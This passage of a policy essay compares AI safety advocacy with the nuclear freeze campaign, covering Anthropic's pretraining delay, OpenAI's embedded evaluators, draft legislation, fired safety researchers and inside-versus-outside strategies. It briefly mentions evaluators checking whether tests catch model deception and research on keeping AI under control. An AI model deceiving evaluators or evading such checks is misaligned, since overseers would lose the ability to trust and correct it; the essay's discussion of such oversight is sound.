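OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each of which will study a particular question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

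Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

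Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He seems to be right, since real employees don't need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. He also notes that OpenAI cited the White House Accord in its announcement, which sets a lower standard, and didn't mention the pledge. Still, METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

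### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, in which he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow.

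For an experimental period, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's CEO called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no security incident had prompted it. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of commitment than OpenAI's pauses, which followed accidents.

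However, the pause is small next to the acceleration that worries him. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that speed, a year of work produces almost 23 months of progress at the old pace. Stopping all research for six weeks would reduce this to about 20 months, and Anthropic stopped only one part of its research. The pause was also much shorter than Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, which lasted eighteen months.

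Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptic's case. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining starts. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. Amodei presented the delay as safety leadership only after the shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic still released new models on schedule, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay came out.

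The prospectus strengthens the evidence that the delay happened, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement there could bring legal penalties. The rise in the share price is hard to interpret, since index funds had to buy the stock that day. But the objection about verification is good, and Anthropic could easily answer it by letting METR's staff, who are already in the building, confirm the planned and actual dates.

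Anthropic gave up more in an earlier delay. Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. The delay came before his September essay and around the time Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, so the company has sometimes acted better than it promised in writing.

In November, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time. It called on other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to track the pace of progress. A coordinated slowdown would need a measure like this, just as a test ban needed seismometers, though companies would have to let someone check the numbers.

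### What the companies ask of legislators

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Amodei wanted mandatory testing for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

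A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress later leaked. It was a variation on the FRONTIER Act and would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised it because it appeared to stop states from blocking dangerous systems while making it extremely hard for federal officials to do so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft had some good provisions but was not clearly better than no bill.

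Amodei answered Calvin at length, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he then took a stronger public position than the draft's. He argued that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply with federal law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also wants officials to be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, a power that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lacks.

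It's unclear which of these Anthropic would fight for. A company's private drafts are usually better evidence of what it wants than its public essays, just as Reagan's private papers are better evidence than his speeches. But the essay came later, and Calvin's criticism may have changed the company's position. Advocates can now quote Amodei to any legislator who receives a weaker draft from his lobbyists.

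The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. OpenAI specified in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how to measure a model's dangers, set thresholds or assess companies. If Congress passed the plan as written, state protections could disappear before federal ones were working.

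### The people who work there

Employees differ from their employers and sometimes oppose them. In July 2026 staff at the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier laboratories. The letter came two months before Amodei's essay of almost the same name, so the employees may have influenced him, or at least shown him that many of the people he hires would welcome a slowdown.

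At the start of October OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He also says that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

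OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. SB 53's protection for employees who raise concerns is hard to use when the employer says it fired someone for another reason.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision and that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. He left before his shares had vested, which was a real sacrifice, but a researcher who resigns also gives up any influence over the next model.

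Most of these employees are closer to Farah's "institutional activists" than to allies, because they can't change company policy themselves. But they have bargaining power as a group, because the companies compete for a small number of skilled people. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. In 2026 employees' objections led OpenAI's president to cancel a $25 million political donation. Advocates who can persuade a few hundred more researchers may therefore gain some influence over the heads of all the laboratories.

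### Ally, competitor or both

Amodei defends his own role by arguing that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. In his second essay he argues that a careful company can lead rivals to copy its practices, because job candidates and customers prefer it. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators fits this theory, though OpenAI has kept the promise only in part.

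The theory requires Anthropic to stay near the front, and Amodei admits that this speeds up the whole field. A leader can sincerely believe such a theory, as Reagan believed in building up arms in order to disarm, and still use it to put off restraint. According to Calvin, Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei writes that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

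Sacks gives a less generous explanation. In October 2025, while he was still advising Trump, he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it. A coordinated slowdown would suit whichever company was ahead when it began. Amodei wrote in September that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Reagan objected to the nuclear freeze because he thought it would lock in a Soviet lead, and OpenAI or Meta could make the same objection to a slowdown that began while Anthropic led. But Sacks's explanation doesn't account for Amodei's wish to let officials stop his own company's training.

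In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz mostly accepts that Amodei means what he says but thinks his position falls short. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it, which is the most useful question for advocates who want a verified international pause. If Amodei objects only to stopping alone, he could become their ally once governments made a joint pause possible, but if he objects to stopping at all, he is their ally only on milder rules.

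These explanations predict different conduct:

| Explanation | Who holds it | Conduct that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The head wants limits and will pay for them | Amodei, about Anthropic | Extends a delay while rivals release better models |
| Limits protect a leading company | Sacks, about Anthropic | Drops support for a slowdown after falling behind |
| Caution is good publicity | Tech Trenches, about Anthropic | Announces delays that nobody else can confirm and that don't affect sales |
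| The company wants weaker rules | Calvin, about Anthropic's draft bill | Sends legislators weaker proposals than it publishes |

Some of this has already happened. The draft bill is evidence for Calvin's view, and the long delay of Mythos is evidence for Amodei's. The same company can do both because its lobbyists and safety researchers want different things, and its chief executive also has to satisfy investors.

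METR has also given Anthropic a harder test than the delay. The company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly double the fastest rate before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands. In January Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start pretraining, and Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if it isn't.

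## What goes wrong when a movement relies on allies, and what reduces the risk?

A movement that relies on an elite ally can lose its gains when the ally leaves office. It may also get a weaker version of what it asked for, lose supporters who think the ally is now doing the work, become identified with one party, or hold back criticism to keep the ally's goodwill. All five have happened to antinuclear campaigners, and AI safety advocates have already experienced several.

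### When the ally leaves office

Reagan needed two-thirds of the Senate to bring the United States into the INF Treaty, but a later president could take it out alone. The treaty let either country withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and Obama stayed in the treaty while trying to get Russia to comply. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave, gave formal notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned.

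Gorbachev and George Shultz wrote a joint article in the Washington Post asking both governments to save the treaty, but both men had been out of office for decades. David Cortright, a former head of SANE, claimed in The Nation that "in some respects the peace movement owns this agreement" and called for public pressure to preserve it, but no movement was still large enough to apply much pressure. A more committed president might have kept the treaty in force longer but could not have made Russia obey it.

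By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. This was harder to reverse than their promise not to build more, which either country could end with a letter. Both have since built some new missiles of the same range, but they had to design and pay for them first.

New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. Trump had not extended it when he left office in January 2021. Joe Biden did so within two weeks of taking office, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, though he said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never formally agreed to it, and the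 treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The new submarines, bombers and missiles that Obama promised in order to win Republican votes for New START are still in production or development. Contractors and members of Congress whose districts build them have a reason to defend the weapons' budgets, but no comparable group had a reason to defend the treaty's limits. In *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026), Meyer tells activists that their victories take a very long time and may not last.

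### What became of the AI policies of 2023

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, such as writing guidance on testing and rules for their own use of AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to identify all actions taken under the order that might hold back American AI, and to suspend or rescind them. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports but had not finalised it, so there was no reporting regulation to repeal.

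Parts of the order survived elsewhere. The 10²⁶ threshold is now in California's SB 53, which Trump can't revoke. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's rules for government use of AI but kept each agency's chief AI officer and required extra checks on high-impact uses. Agencies that buy AI systems need someone to manage those systems under any president.

The US AI Safety Institute also survived. Biden's officials had created it within the Commerce Department in 2023 without a statute of its own. Its director left in February 2025, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. That September it published an evaluation of models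 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The centre kept its testers and its agreements with companies because the new administration had a use for them.

In Britain the ally was Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister. He put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. There the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. But Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, so when he lost the July 2024 election he left no law binding AI companies.

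Labour kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit changed less than the new name suggests. A few months later, the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. By then it employed many technical specialists whom the government could not easily have replaced, and no minister had anything to gain by dismissing them.

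Sunak's series of summits changed more. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks. The third, in Paris, was called the AI Action Summit, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the AI Impact Summit. Each host chose its own agenda. But an international scientific report on AI risks, commissioned at Bletchley, has continued under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a second edition in 2026. It has its own writers and a panel of experts nominated by many governments, so it doesn't depend on one host.

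In October 2025 Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and said he would give the money to charity. He may still believe what he said at Bletchley, but he now advises companies that AI safety advocates want governments to regulate.

### When the demand is weakened

An ally in office needs votes, and may have to give up part of a bill to win each one. A movement that has told its supporters to back the bill finds it hard to denounce it once it no longer does much. The clearest case in the freeze campaign is the House resolution of 1983, which did not stop any weapons, and Scott Wiener's second AI bill is a milder case.

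Forsberg saw the problem at the time. She told ZNetwork that she had wanted Congress to fund new nuclear weapons only if the president offered a freeze and the Soviet Union refused it. Reagan would have had to make the offer or lose the money. The plan would probably have failed, since the House could not even get a majority against the MX missile in November 1983. But losing a vote on funding would have shown the campaign which of its allies were willing to give something up, something it learned little about from winning a vote on a statement.

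### When supporters go home

At its height the freeze campaign had about 1,800 local chapters and between 45,000 and 72,000 volunteers, according to Kleidman (1994). It employed 25 people nationally and the equivalent of 55 in states and towns. Its political arm, Freeze Voter '84, grew even faster. It had no office or staff in June 1983. By the November 1984 election it had 20 full-time employees, affiliates in 32 states, 20,000 volunteers and nearly $3.5 million, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Freeze Voter Records*, but afterward it had only one full-time employee.

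The rest of the campaign shrank more slowly. By 1987 Freeze Voter's director, Chip Reynolds, acknowledged that the movement was losing momentum. Local groups were spending much of their time on internal problems, and the number of peace organisations asking for money confused potential donors. Freeze Voter and the main campaign had discussed merging since 1985 but decided election law made it impractical. The main campaign merged with SANE instead in December 1987. All of Freeze Voter's staff planned to resign after the 1988 elections, and its board dissolved the organisation in February 1989.

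Cortright thinks movements lose people by succeeding. "It's not normal to go to meetings on weekends," he told ZNetwork, and people had done it because they were frightened. This explains SANE's decline after the 1963 test ban better than it explains the freeze's decline. Freeze Voter lost most of its staff in the winter of 1984, when there was no treaty and Gorbachev was not yet in power. A House resolution and a president who had begun to talk about peace could have persuaded supporters that they were no longer needed, but a crushing election defeat could also have persuaded them that they could do no good.

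Kleidman reports a more specific charge by sympathetic critics, including Meyer. They say that after the setbacks of 1983 and 1984 the national staff failed to give the campaign direction and in effect handed its leadership to politicians, which left volunteers with little to do. This is plausible, because the campaign had grown by giving people local tasks, such as collecting signatures for ballot measures, and volunteers could not amend bills in Congress.

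Allies were only one cause of the movement's decline. Wittner points out that news coverage fell rapidly after 1983, and Forsberg blamed the usual splintering of peace groups and, later, real progress in arms control. Freeze Voter would also have shrunk after any election, as political committees do. *Economic pressures and the INF Treaty*, from the antinuclear group NuclearBan.US, claims that the protests of 1981 to 1984 changed nothing in American nuclear policy and that the movement nearly died out after Reagan's re-election. The first claim leaves out the early opening of strategic arms talks, but the second is only slightly exaggerated.

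The decline mattered most after the Cold War ended, when presidents had an unusual chance to go further than START I but few people were protesting to demand it. The Nation concluded in 2007 that no successor to either the freeze movement or Reagan had emerged.

### When the cause becomes one party's

A party has less reason to act on a movement's demands if it expects the movement's votes anyway. The freeze began with sponsors from both parties. By 1984 it was in the Democratic platform, more than 150 Freeze Voter activists were delegates at the Democratic convention, and the group was making an "all-out attempt" to replace Reagan with Walter Mondale. The group had little choice but to oppose Reagan, who rejected the freeze, but Mondale gave it little in return. Forsberg complained that Mondale said he supported the freeze but didn't offer to stop any weapon, and Maar notes that he didn't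 make arms control a defining issue of the election.

The other party also has less reason to listen. In 1984, polls still showed broad support for a freeze, and the candidates Freeze Voter backed won 25 of the 35 House races and four of the eight Senate races it targeted. But after Reagan's landslide, the White House could treat the freeze as something voters had rejected along with Mondale. Daniel Ellsberg, the former defense official who leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought the landslide meant that most people who supported a freeze did not consider it very important. If he was right, a president could safely ignore their support because it didn't decide their votes.

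Biden's AI order had the same problem. It dealt with dangerous models alongside civil rights, workers' interests and algorithmic discrimination. Those may all deserve attention, but combining them let opponents reject the safety tests without arguing against them. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas".

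### When advocates soften their criticism

People who depend on an ally for access have a reason not to annoy that ally. This is the hardest failure to document, because someone who decides not to criticise a senator or a company usually leaves no record of the decision.

In May 1960, shortly before a large SANE rally in New York, Senator Thomas Dodd questioned its organiser, Henry Abrams, about communist ties. Abrams refused to answer. When he would not answer SANE's questions either, Norman Cousins, who knew Dodd, removed him. SANE then barred communists and made its chapters apply for charters. Many volunteers thought this timid, Kleidman writes, and some left the movement altogether. SANE lost members it needed but kept its respectability. Kennedy would hardly have used Cousins as a messenger to Khrushchev two years later if Congress had been accusing his organisation of sheltering communists.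 The members who left could still reasonably have thought SANE had given up too much.

Funders can restrict what people say more directly, through contracts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done unusually well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems. One of Epoch's leaders apologised and said their contract had prevented them from revealing the partnership earlier. Advocates rely on Epoch's research, though it is not a campaign group. A contract that can keep a funder's name out of a paper can presumably also keep out facts that are more inconvenient to the funder.

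### What protects a gain, and what it costs

A law or a budget usually lasts longer than a speech. Mark Hatfield's law against American nuclear tests allowed them to resume if another country tested. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, but the United States did not resume. By then Congress was paying the weapons laboratories, which had fought Carter's test ban, billions of dollars to maintain warheads without explosions, so they no longer needed tests to stay in business. Funding the people who would lose from a limit may protect the limit better than its wording does.

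Statutes take longer to win, however, and sponsors often weaken them before they pass. Presidents don't always obey them, either. In 2019 Congress required the president to give it 120 days' notice before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed over each other's territory to observe their forces. Trump's administration left the next year without waiting the 120 days, and argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. AI safety advocates should still prefer a weak law with its own staff and money to an impressive executive order, because a new president can't revoke a law on his first day and a later Congress can strengthen it.

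Sponsors in both parties make it harder for an incoming government to treat a policy as its predecessor's, but advocates usually have to narrow their demands to get them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden, both signed it. Their signatures show that the concern isn't confined to one party, but neither of them can vote on a bill. Advocates who want Republican votes in Congress will probably have to leave other causes out of their bills, and some of their Democratic supporters will object.

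Independent money and members would help a movement survive a change of ally. The Emergency Peace Campaign of the 1930s had neither, and it lasted two years. Wealthy Quaker families paid for most of it, and it had 200 staff at its peak. It claimed almost 1,700 chapters, but most consisted of one or two people who helped with meetings planned by the national office. SANE never had more than 12 paid staff before 1963, but a handful of its chapters kept going through the lean years, so there was still an organisation for the freeze campaign to merge with.

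Large donors also expect obedience. Harold Willens, the businessman who financed much of California's freeze measure in 1982, made decisions in Los Angeles and assumed that activists in the rest of the state would follow them. The activists resented this, but his money helped win a close vote. AI safety groups face a harder choice about whether to rely on large donors, because some of theirs are tied to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for much of their work, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic is also the largest known donor to the political network that supports their candidates. Small donations would free the groups from depending on these donors, but could not soon replace their money.

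Advocates can also tie their support to what an ally does. If the freeze campaign had counted only House members who opposed the MX missile as allies, its list would have been shorter but more reliable. But the campaign would also have lost some members who were useful on other votes.

PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, has tried this with a company. Google had made the Seoul promises, but in March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing a safety report. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing the company of breaking its word. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and it suffered no penalty. But PauseAI could at least point to a particular promise and a date, which it couldn't have done with a general statement of concern.

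Allies in several institutions are probably the best protection against a single election. Biden could save New START in 2021 because the Senate had already approved it and the Russians still wanted it. California kept a version of Biden's reporting threshold after Trump had revoked the original. But several allies will want different things. Forsberg complained that in 1984 each Democratic candidate offered to stop a different weapon, when the point of the freeze campaign was to stop them all. Allies may also be less independent of each other than they look. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other.

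### Inside or outside

AI safety advocates disagree about how much of this risk to take. They disagree mostly about whether to work with the laboratories, since even the groups that refuse to do so want something from governments.

PauseAI asks for a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It holds legal protests and recruits volunteers to lobby politicians. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, argued in a 2023 essay that AI safety advocates had relied too much on private influence and neglected the public, who were already more worried than the experts had assumed. ControlAI tells legislators directly about the danger of extinction. After briefing more than seventy British politicians, it reported in 2025 that few knew much about AI's risks and that many were willing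 to listen.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the problem since 2000, wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, advised advocates to say plainly what they fear and not hide it behind smaller concerns. He believes officials take an extinction risk more seriously when the speaker isn't embarrassed by it. MIRI also helped to start one of the companies whose frontier work it now wants to stop. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that MIRI ran under its former name.

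Advocates of working inside AI companies answer that someone will make decisions there whether or not worried people join. Anthropic argues in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety research can only be done on the most capable models, so a careful developer has to build them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, makes a more modest case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that is rushing and mostly indifferent to the danger, but has about ten employees who care. They would have little computing power and less authority, but they could still adopt safeguards that require few resources, especially if researchers outside had already worked out which ones were best. His argument doesn't require the head of the company to be an ally.

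OpenAI has provided a discouraging test. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, and Leike continued similar research at Anthropic.

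This is evidence against relying on a company's promises and weaker evidence against taking jobs there. Shlegeris's ten employees might reduce the danger from a particular model, but they couldn't bring about the pause that PauseAI and MIRI want, because their colleagues would continue without them. Protesters outside the company, meanwhile, can't fix a safeguard they aren't allowed to examine. The two kinds of work conflict most when one organisation tries to do both, since a group that needs a company's permission to test its models will hesitate to protest outside its offices.
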